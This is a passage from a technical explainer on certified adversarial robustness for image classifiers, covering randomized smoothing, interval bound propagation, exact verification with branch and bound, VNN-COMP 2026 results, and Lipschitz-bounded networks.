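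Each vote is a full run of the network. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card, with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer votes. With 100 votes, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. Reducing that to 1% took 10,000 votes. An attacker can exploit this by making a change just inside the certified radius, which cannot make another label win but can bring two labels so close to a tie that a small number of votes cannot separate them and the classifier abstains.

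The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the 100,000 copies might overstate the label's true share of the vote. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a competing method whose certificates involve no sampling, smoothing usually keeps the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but even that rate rules it out for security-critical uses. The paper overstates the difficulty of lowering the rate when it says this would take many more samples, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the failure probability. If the designer demands a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, a cryptographer's standard, the cap for 100,000 votes falls from 3.8σ to 3.1σ, and the radius in the worked example falls from 0.64 to about 0.62. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that their certified accuracy depended little on the confidence level.

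*LipNeXt*'s other criticism, that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, is harder to answer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It does this by calculating how the noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. This loses some of the simplicity of the original method, in which a plain vote count is valid however the network behaves between samples.

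### Results on ImageNet

A certificate is only useful if f labels noisy pictures correctly, and an ordinary network does this badly because it was not trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore added the same noise to the training pictures. Other groups refined the training, for example by including adversarial examples or combining several networks. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues instead left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it, a network that tries to remove the noise. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

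The largest jump came when Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by removing Gaussian noise from training pictures at many different noise levels. This is the task that smoothing sets. Carlini and colleagues rescaled the noisy picture, picked the noise level that matched σ, ran a single denoising step and passed the result to a standard classifier. They trained nothing themselves. Their comparison with earlier work gives these certified accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

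| Method | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First certified ImageNet model (2019) | 16 | – | – | – | – |
| Training on noise, with the tight formula (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Purpose-built denoiser (2020) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Specially trained ensemble (2021) | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

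The best earlier result at radius 0.5 was 57%, so the diffusion denoiser gained 14 points. Much of this gain probably came from scale. The classifier had 305 million parameters and was trained on additional data, and the denoiser had another 552 million parameters. Without noise, the classifier classified 88.6% of images correctly, which no ResNet-50 from 2019 approached.

At radius 3 the diffusion denoiser did ten points worse than the 2021 ensemble. Such a radius needs heavy noise, which removes much of the picture's detail, and a denoiser that fills in the missing parts partly determines what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues made this argument against running the denoiser for many steps, and found that one step gave the classifier more accurate input. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra denoising steps add variance. The number of votes may have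 contributed too. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 per ImageNet picture. At σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence, a radius of 3 then allows at most 3 dissenting votes, whereas 100,000 votes would allow about 100.

Work in 2025 concentrated on these weaknesses. A denoised picture equals the original plus σ times the denoiser's error in estimating the noise, so the pictures the classifier sees differ more from the originals as σ grows. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise patterns that made this error most harmful and trained the classifier on the results. They reported new best results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, dropped the separate denoiser and trained one network to represent a picture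 in the same way at neighbouring noise levels. On ImageNet they improved on the 2022 method by 5.3 points on average and by up to 11.6 at larger radii, with 85 times less computation. One of the slower diffusion methods had needed 52 minutes for a single picture. The new network's accuracy was still rising with model size and batch size at the largest sizes they tested.

These are substantial gains in accuracy, but the certified radii have barely grown. Adding the full 11.6 points to the 2022 figure at radius 3 gives about 25%, close to the ensemble's 2021 result. The radius of 0.5 in the headline results, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, is a third of one brightness step per coordinate. At radius 1.5, which is about enough to change every coordinate by one step, neither the ensemble nor the diffusion denoiser certified more than 40% of pictures.

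### More noise means less picture

For a given p_A, the radius grows in proportion to σ, but more noise also lowers accuracy. To cover the standard ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on an ImageNet image, a certificate needs an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With p_A = 0.9, this requires σ ≈ 9.5, a standard deviation more than nine times the full range from black to white. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 3.2. Most experiments use values between 0.25 and 1. The smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of unattacked ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

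Cohen and colleagues expected higher resolution to help. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture seven times in each direction, to the size of an ImageNet picture, turns each original pixel into a block of 49 copies. Averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of √49 = 7. The classifier can then tolerate seven times as much noise with the same vote, so the ℓ2 radius is seven times as large and the guarantee per coordinate does not shrink.

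Real high-resolution photographs, though, contain fine detail that enlargements lack, and a classifier with a thousand labels needs some of it. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the 2019 method certified 43% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet, so the larger pictures helped a little but did not come close to increasing the radius sevenfold. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, observe that the winning label's vote share is almost the same across datasets. The ℓ2 radius then also stays about the same, and the largest uniform change it covers shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers 5.8 brightness steps per coordinate on MNIST, 2.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet.

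### The barrier for ℓ∞

The ℓp norm of a change δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it spreads equally in all directions. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. This is true for p < 2, where Laplace noise, for example, gives certificates in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. But in 2020 three groups proved that nothing similar is possible for p > 2.

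*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for p above 2 and a broad class of noise distributions that are independent and identical across coordinates, the largest certifiable ℓp radius falls with the input dimension d at least as fast as d^(1/p − 1/2). For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies d by 49 and divides the ℓ∞ bound by 7.

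Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise at all, including noise that is correlated between pixels. Suppose that some distribution certifies an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier, provided that the winning label leads by a given margin. One possible base classifier is a detector that tries to tell plain noise from noise shifted by an allowed change. If the certificate is valid, the shift can hardly affect the detector's votes, so the noise must be wide enough to hide it. Changes within an ℓ∞ radius of ε can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, and there are at least d/2 directions at right angles to one another that contain changes this long. The noise has to hide all of them, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared widths add up. For a fixed margin, 99% of the pixels therefore need noise with a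 variance of at least some constant times

ε² d^(1 − 2/p).

For ℓ∞, the noise variance grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The same argument shows that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing by √d is close to the best smoothing can do for ℓ∞, so a different choice of noise could not do much better than the 0.4/255 in the worked example.

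*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang et al., 2020) uses geometry to reach a more general result. Smoothing assigns a probability distribution to every input, and it works well if nearby inputs get distributions that are hard to tell apart while distant inputs get clearly different ones. Whether such an assignment exists depends on a property of the norm called cotype. Gaussian smoothing provides such an assignment for ℓ2 in any number of dimensions.

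### Does the ℓ2 radius shrink too?

A 2021 theorem seems to contradict this. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, derived upper bounds on the ℓ2 radius that contain a factor of 1/√d. The bounds apply to any smoothing noise with a continuous density q that is symmetric about the origin, meaning that q(z) = q(−z). A poster by Wu and colleagues gives one of them as

r < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹(p_A/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷)),

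where Ψ⁻¹(s) is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains a share s of the noise.

For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the theorem's bound on the ℓ2 radius stays near 5σ in any high dimension. The noise nearly always has a length close to σ√d, so Ψ⁻¹ is also about σ√d, and the two factors of √d cancel. Later papers often cite the theorem as proof that the radius falls as 1/√d, but the bound does so only if the total length of the noise stays fixed while the number of pixels grows. The poster's plot assumes this by setting σ = 1/√d. At a fixed σ, the theorem hardly matters for Gaussian smoothing in practice, because 100,000 votes already limit the radius to 3.8σ.

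The theorem still leaves little room for another symmetric noise distribution of the same total length to protect much better than the Gaussian in ℓ2. Wu and colleagues also note that training on noise eases the problem in practice, because a classifier that stays accurate under wider noise can use a larger σ.

### Is the certificate or the classifier to blame?

All these theorems concern certificates that must hold for every base classifier with a given vote share. A real network is only one such classifier, and it may be much more robust than the worst one. Attacks show that there is some gap between the certified radius and the network's actual robustness, but that the gap is limited. When Cohen and colleagues attacked certified ImageNet images, they could change some labels at 1.5 times the certified radius.

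In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) attribute the shrinking radius to the certificate. The vote share gives the fraction of noisy copies with the wrong label but not where they lie. If they form a narrow cone, moving the input toward it lowers the correct label's share much less than moving toward a flat boundary with the same fraction behind it. The standard certificate always assumes the flat boundary. For noise spread uniformly over a ball, they proved that this gap widens with the dimension. In the extreme case, the cone shrinks to nothing and the classifier gives one label everywhere, yet in high dimensions the certified vote share after an attack falls to almost zero. Gaussian noise avoids this failure, since a true share of 1 gives an infinite radius, but its certificate also ignores the curvature of the boundary.

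They also measured how often the standard certificate can be improved. If it is the best possible certificate for a picture, the vote share must fall when the ball of noise grows slightly. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained on uniform noise, the share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified pictures, so a better certificate exists for those pictures. Finding it requires testing the network with more kinds of noise. Using enough kinds brings the certificate as close to perfect as desired, but in the general proof the number required grows exponentially with the dimension.

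Li and colleagues showed that sampling from a second noise distribution can substantially increase the certified radius if the classifier meets a certain condition. Their method, double sampling, takes a second vote with noise confined to a smaller ball and certifies against only those classifiers that match both votes. If f makes essentially no errors within a ball that contains a fixed share of the Gaussian noise, and the smoothing itself uses a modified Gaussian, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d, so the bound grows with image size. At ImageNet's size and σ = 0.5, it is about 3.9, or 2.6 brightness steps per coordinate. This is consistent with the theorem of Blum and colleagues, which covers noise that works for every classifier, because double sampling's bound requires the extra condition on f.

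No finite number of samples can confirm that condition exactly. Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet network may nearly satisfy it for a significant portion of inputs. Using only what sampling can establish, double sampling consistently certified larger radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The review *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) identifies double sampling as a possible solution to the dimension problem, along with methods that first reduce the number of dimensions.

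A better certificate can only reveal robustness that the smoothed classifier already has. Pictures that the noise has made unrecognizable, or that have an adversarial example just outside the certified radius, need a different classifier. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) built one that splits each picture into two half-size pictures, each made from one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block of pixels. Each half gets its own noise and its own vote, and the classifier averages the vote shares. If both halves reach the share p_A, the certified radius is √2 · σΦ⁻¹(p_A), about 41% more than in ordinary smoothing for the same σ and p_A.

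This advantage is smaller than it appears. If neighbouring pixels were exact duplicates, a classifier could average them in pairs and tolerate √2 times as much noise on the whole picture, which would give ordinary smoothing the same radius. With two equal halves, the bound of Wu and colleagues rises by a constant factor, but its dependence on d stays the same.

Xia and colleagues measured modest gains on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 48.4% to 52.0%, from 54.0% to 58.4% and from 46.2% to 53.4% with three ways of training the classifier. They tested about 500 pictures, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. At radius 2, they reported a rise from 0% to between 21% and 29%, but the baseline was 0% because they ran ordinary smoothing only at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, where 100,000 votes cannot certify a radius above 1.9. With σ = 1, ordinary smoothing had already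 reached 19% at radius 2 in 2019.

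## Interval bounds, exact verification and the price of a provable network

Randomized smoothing needs many thousands of runs of the network per image and gives only weak ℓ∞ guarantees on large images. Other certificates are computed directly from the network's weights, without sampling, so they carry no statistical chance of error, and they suit the ℓ∞ norm. Computing the exact set of outputs over a region of inputs takes far too long for most networks, so verifiers compute an outer bound on that set. Designers usually have to train the network specially to make the bound tight enough to prove anything.

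### Interval bound propagation

The simplest outer bound gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the limits on the pixels and works out the limits for each layer in turn. It is convenient to store each range as a centre μ and a half-width r. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the centre is the original picture and the half-width is 8/255 for every coordinate. A typical network alternates two operations:

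1. A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of offsets. The centre becomes Wμ + b and the half-width becomes |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
2. An activation function then acts on each neuron separately. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output never falls when its input rises, so the new range runs from ReLU(μ − r) to ReLU(μ + r).

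If a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output interval has centre 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and half-width 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. The half-width uses the absolute values of the weights because, in the worst case, an attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂ at the same time. The neuron reaches the upper limit of 0.8 at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4.

The last layer gives a range of scores for each label. If the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no change within the radius can alter the prediction. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

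On an ordinary network it almost never produces a certificate, because the ranges widen too quickly from layer to layer. Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that training can correct this. They build a worst-case list of scores, in which the correct label gets its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. The usual training loss rises when the correct label's score falls or a wrong label's score rises, so the loss on this list is at least as large as the loss on any input within the radius. Training then minimizes

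κ · loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, while the radius grows from zero to its final value. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the original method had to spread this increase over hundreds of passes through the training data to keep training stable. Later researchers shortened the schedule, partly by starting from smaller random weights, which keeps the ranges from growing too large early on.

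### Why the ranges widen

IBP stores a separate range for each neuron and nothing about how the neurons vary together. A two-neuron example shows how much this can cost. The matrix

H = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. It is its own inverse, so two such layers return the original input, and so do ten. If each input can vary by r, each output of the ten-layer network can also vary by exactly r. But the absolute values in each row of H add up to √2, so IBP multiplies the half-width by √2 at every layer. After ten layers, it has grown by a factor of (√2)¹⁰ = 32. Starting from 8/255, the half-width reaches 256/255, which is more than the whole brightness scale from black to white.

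The error starts at the first layer. The first output reaches its maximum only when both inputs are at their maximum, and the second output is then at the midpoint of its range. The possible pairs of outputs form a square standing on one corner. IBP replaces it with the smallest upright square that contains it, which has twice the area and includes corners that no input can reach. IBP then computes the next layer's bounds as if those corners were possible.

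The ranges grow more in wide layers. A linear layer with 1,000 inputs and random weights, scaled so that a typical signal keeps its size, widens them about 25-fold. Training with IBP has to find weights that avoid most of this growth, which restricts what the network can compute.

### Linear bounds and exact verification

Multiplying the ten matrices together before computing any range would give the exact answer, since their product leaves the input unchanged. Linear relaxations apply this idea to real networks. They bound each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of constants, so that contributions from the same pixel can cancel. The obstacle is ReLU, which has a bend at zero. If a neuron's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that it is on for some allowed inputs and off for others. The smallest convex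 region that contains all its possible inputs and outputs is a triangle:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where h is the neuron's output.

Consider a network with two hidden neurons that computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The largest value y can take is 2. IBP gives each neuron an upper limit of 2, and so proves only that y ≤ 4. With triangles, each neuron's output is at most (z + 2)/2. Adding the two limits cancels x₂ and leaves y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Both methods are sound, meaning that they never certify a false claim. Neither is complete, since a complete verifier settles every claim, and neither method can prove the true claim that y never exceeds 2.5.

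A ReLU network is linear once the on or off state of every neuron is fixed, so a complete verifier can check each combination of states separately. With n unstable neurons, though, there can be 2ⁿ combinations. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some allowed input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm works for all networks and properties unless P = NP. Their proof turns logic formulas into networks. Each input represents a true-or-false variable, a few ReLUs compute whether each clause of the formula holds, and the network can reach a certain output only if some assignment makes the whole formula true.

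In cryptography, a hard problem protects the defender. Here the hard problem is the defender's own, because the defender needs to solve it to obtain a proof. But NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, and current verifiers settle many practical cases with a method called branch and bound:

1. Attack the network. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the claim is false.
2. Otherwise, compute a bound with linear relaxations. If the bound proves the claim, stop.
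3. If it does not, pick an unstable neuron and consider separately the inputs that turn it on and those that turn it off. In each case the neuron is linear and its triangle shrinks to a line.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every case that remains open.

In the small network, splitting on the first neuron gives a bound of 2 when it is off, but still 3 when it is on. Splitting the second case on the other neuron lowers the bound to 2 in both halves. The verifier has then found the exact maximum by examining three cases instead of all four combinations. On a larger network, good bounds can rule out most combinations in the same way, but in the worst case the number of cases still grows exponentially.

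### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors. The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. It narrowly beat Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

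Progress since Katz and colleagues' paper is clearest on the networks they studied, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs. Checking one property originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties in the benchmark, with a time limit of just under two minutes per property.

Image classifiers are harder because every pixel can change. α,β-CROWN was tested on two networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred labels. It settled 80% of the 200 tasks within 100 seconds each, proving 127 properties and finding 33 counterexamples. The benchmark excluded images that basic linear bounds could certify, so the tool would have settled a larger share of an ordinary test set. However, the networks had been trained with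 these bounds, so the result does not apply to every network of that size.

Another benchmark contains 60 deliberately difficult tasks on networks trained for certification. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them (63%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. A baseline that used only attacks and linear bounds, without splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but produced no proofs.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The competition's vision transformers, which take CIFAR-10 images, have fewer than 80,000 parameters because the proposers kept them small enough to be worth attempting. The classifier in the 2022 smoothing work on ImageNet had 305 million parameters.

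Verifiers can themselves contain bugs. The organizers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks test for such errors by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, or by encoding logic formulas whose answers the organizers already know. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues aim to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

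### Limits of the relaxations

The bound of 3 in the small example is the best that any method can achieve by treating each ReLU separately, because the triangle is the tightest convex description of a single neuron. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) showed that many published verifiers belong to one family with a common optimum. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute that optimum for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it did little to close the gap between the errors that attacks could cause and the errors that verifiers could rule out.

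Better bounds have to relate several neurons to one another. In the example, the sum of the two hidden outputs never exceeds x₁ + 1, and adding this constraint lowers the bound from 3 to the true value of 2. The semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used to tighten their 35% error bound on MNIST also relates neurons, so the barrier does not apply to it. α,β-CROWN adds joint constraints called cutting planes. Splitting on neurons also gets past the barrier.

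IBP is weaker still, and two theorems about its limits seem to conflict. Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that for any continuous function and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and for which the range IBP computes on any box of inputs is within the tolerance of the function's true range. But the same three researchers proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid robustness specification over those points that IBP cannot prove.

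The theorems are compatible because in the 2020 theorem the network is chosen to suit a given function and tolerance, while in the 2021 theorem the specification is chosen to be too demanding for a given network. So a suitable network, possibly enormous, exists for any given task with some tolerance, but no single network makes IBP sufficient for every valid specification. Neither theorem shows that training will find a suitable network. The 2021 paper also has a stronger negative result for networks with only one hidden layer. For any radius below half the distance between neighbouring points, there are datasets that no such network can classify with an IBP proof.

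### Why looser bounds train better

In experiments, networks trained with IBP usually end up with higher certified accuracy than networks trained with tighter linear relaxations, even though tighter bounds prove more about a finished network. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues investigated this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). Their explanation, as summarized by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), is that tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to optimize.

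The linear method CROWN illustrates the discontinuity. For an unstable neuron, it bounds the ReLU from below with the line h = z if u is larger than −l, and with the line h = 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the weights can make u exceed −l, which switches the line and makes the bound jump. IBP does not switch between lines, so its bounds change continuously with the weights.

Melis and colleagues cite a study by Yuhao Mao and others which found that training with IBP tightens a network's interval bounds, while other training methods do not. The 32-fold growth in the earlier example occurs in a network that was not optimized for IBP. After IBP training, the network may be one of the unusual ones for which intervals work well.

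But the restriction lowers accuracy. A 2021 version of IBP certified 53% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 but classified only 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. More recent methods therefore combine IBP, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, with adversarial training, which gives a lower bound. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss). SABR runs an attack, then applies IBP only to a small box around the adversarial example, inside the full region.

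These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The final certificate is still sound because a verifier checks the full region around each test image after training, and its proof does not depend on how the weights were chosen.

Melis and colleagues varied α, which sets the balance between the two losses, from 0.05 to 0.0005 in their own mixed method. As α fell, accuracy on both clean and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed when α became too small.

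Mixed training leaves more work to the verifier. In figures that Kaulen and colleagues compiled for MTL-IBP, fast bounds certified 51% of images at radius 2/255, and branch and bound raised this to 63%. At 8/255, it added less than one percentage point. Branch and bound is slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, they needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks at the smaller radius. They found that a limit of 100 seconds would have produced the same ranking of the best configurations in about 208 hours.

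Two methods from 2026 use a teacher network to help train a verifiable one. CC-Dist, introduced in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), first uses adversarial training to produce a teacher that resists attacks but is hard to verify. It then trains a student network to reproduce the teacher's internal features, using a mixed loss to keep the student verifiable. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to match the teacher's label probabilities instead.

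### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. Each method uses a separate network for each radius. All are ReLU networks except SortNet, which has a specially designed architecture.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2021 version) | 66.8 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| IBP, retuned (2026) | 71.4 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 35.1 |
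| MTL-IBP (2024) | 80.1 | 63.2 | 53.4 | 35.4 |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| MTL-IBP networks in VNN-COMP (2026) | 83.5 | 66.0 | 57.2 | 35.5 |
| SortNet (2022) | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

At a radius of 2/255, about two brightness steps, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks rose by 13 points between the 2021 version of IBP and the best 2026 network, and clean accuracy rose by 17. At 8/255, the usual radius for testing attacks, clean accuracy rose by 8 points but certified accuracy by less than one. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has been marginal since IBP training began. After they tuned the older methods properly, plain IBP was still among the best choices at 8/255 for higher clean accuracy.

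Kaulen and colleagues also found that the published figures are somewhat inflated. Researchers commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test images, which should be used only for the final measurement. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead, every method they tried did worse at 2/255. They treat differences of up to half a point as ties, because repeated training runs vary by about that much. By this standard, AD-CERT's lead over the other 2026 ReLU networks at 8/255 is not significant.

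On MNIST, by contrast, the problem is nearly solved for small changes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, AD-CERT guarantees an error of at most 1.5%, compared with the at most 5.8% that Wong and Kolter guaranteed in 2017. Even at a radius of 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness scale, several methods certify about 94% of digits. Larger and more varied images are still difficult. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist classified 29% correctly when they were unaltered and certified 14% at a radius of a single brightness step.

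### Certified against empirical robustness

De Palma's experiments allow a fair measurement of what a network loses by being made certifiable, because teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture. The attacks in this comparison come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. De Palma computed the certified figures on the first 500 test images, allowing up to ten minutes to verify each one.

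| Radius | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher (adversarial training) | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| 2/255 | Student (certified training) | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| 8/255 | Teacher (adversarial training) | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| 8/255 | Student (certified training) | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |

At the larger radius, a designer who wants proofs gives up 23 points of clean accuracy and about 5 points of accuracy under attack. At 2/255, the losses are only 7 and 3 points. The teacher's certified accuracy is zero because the verifier could not prove any robustness in the time allowed, but its true robustness at 8/255 could be anywhere up to 41.6%. Melis and colleagues got the same result with their own teachers. The verifier certified none of the first ten pictures, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

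Over six training runs at 8/255, De Palma's students averaged 36.4% accuracy under attack and 35.1% certified accuracy, so their true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Unlike in Raghunathan and colleagues' early work, the gap is so small that a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by only about one point. Any larger improvement would require a more robust network.

Such networks exist, but nobody can certify them at this radius. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a then-record 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with about 94% on clean pictures. A large part of the gain over the 47% that Mądry's group had reached came from much larger networks and millions of generated training pictures. The 74% is only an upper bound on true robustness, but it is about twice the certified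 accuracy of the best ReLU networks.

The networks in this comparison also differ in size and training data, so it overstates the loss from certification alone. Architecture matters as well. At 8/255, SortNet certifies about five points more than the best ReLU networks, with similar clean accuracy, but it does much worse at 2/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger radius. SortNet's design limits how much its output can change when its input changes. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that networks with such a limit have the practical advantage of certifying a picture in a single run, without searching through cases.

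## Lipschitz-bounded networks and what larger models have changed

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a classifier computes a single score f(x) for a picture x and answers "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. If f has Lipschitz constant K, changing the picture by δ moves the score by at most K‖δ‖, so the answer stays the same as long as ‖δ‖ is below |f(x)|/K. A designer who knows K can therefore certify a picture with one run of the network and one division.

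With more than two labels, the margin between the highest score and the runner-up takes the place of f(x). Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker who can move this list by a distance s does best to lower the leading score by s/√2 and raise the runner-up by s/√2, which shrinks the margin by √2 · s. The margin's own constant K is therefore √2 · L, and the certified radius is

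r = margin/K = margin/(√2 · L).

If L = 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 for "dog" and 1.4 for "cat", the margin is 0.6 and the radius is about 0.42. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives similar formulas for other norms.

### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

Every network built from linear layers and ReLUs has a finite Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to obtain. In the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

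This product can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer can double the length of some vector, so the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 4¹⁰, about a million. A margin of 10 then certifies a radius of 0.000007, although the true radius is about 7. The product is too large because it counts the most that each layer can stretch an attacker's change, even though each layer here halves the number that the previous layer doubled.

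Dividing every matrix by 2 leaves the certified radius unchanged. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each pair of layers shrinks its input to a quarter. After ten pairs the margin is about a million times smaller, which cancels the gain from the smaller constants.

The problem disappears if no layer stretches one direction more than another. An orthogonal matrix W rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x. The matrix H = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]], for which IBP overestimated the output range 32-fold after ten layers, is orthogonal, so its ℓ2 constant is exactly 1, as is the product for ten copies. A ball of inputs is still a ball after rotation, whereas IBP has to enclose a rotated box in a larger box aligned with the axes.

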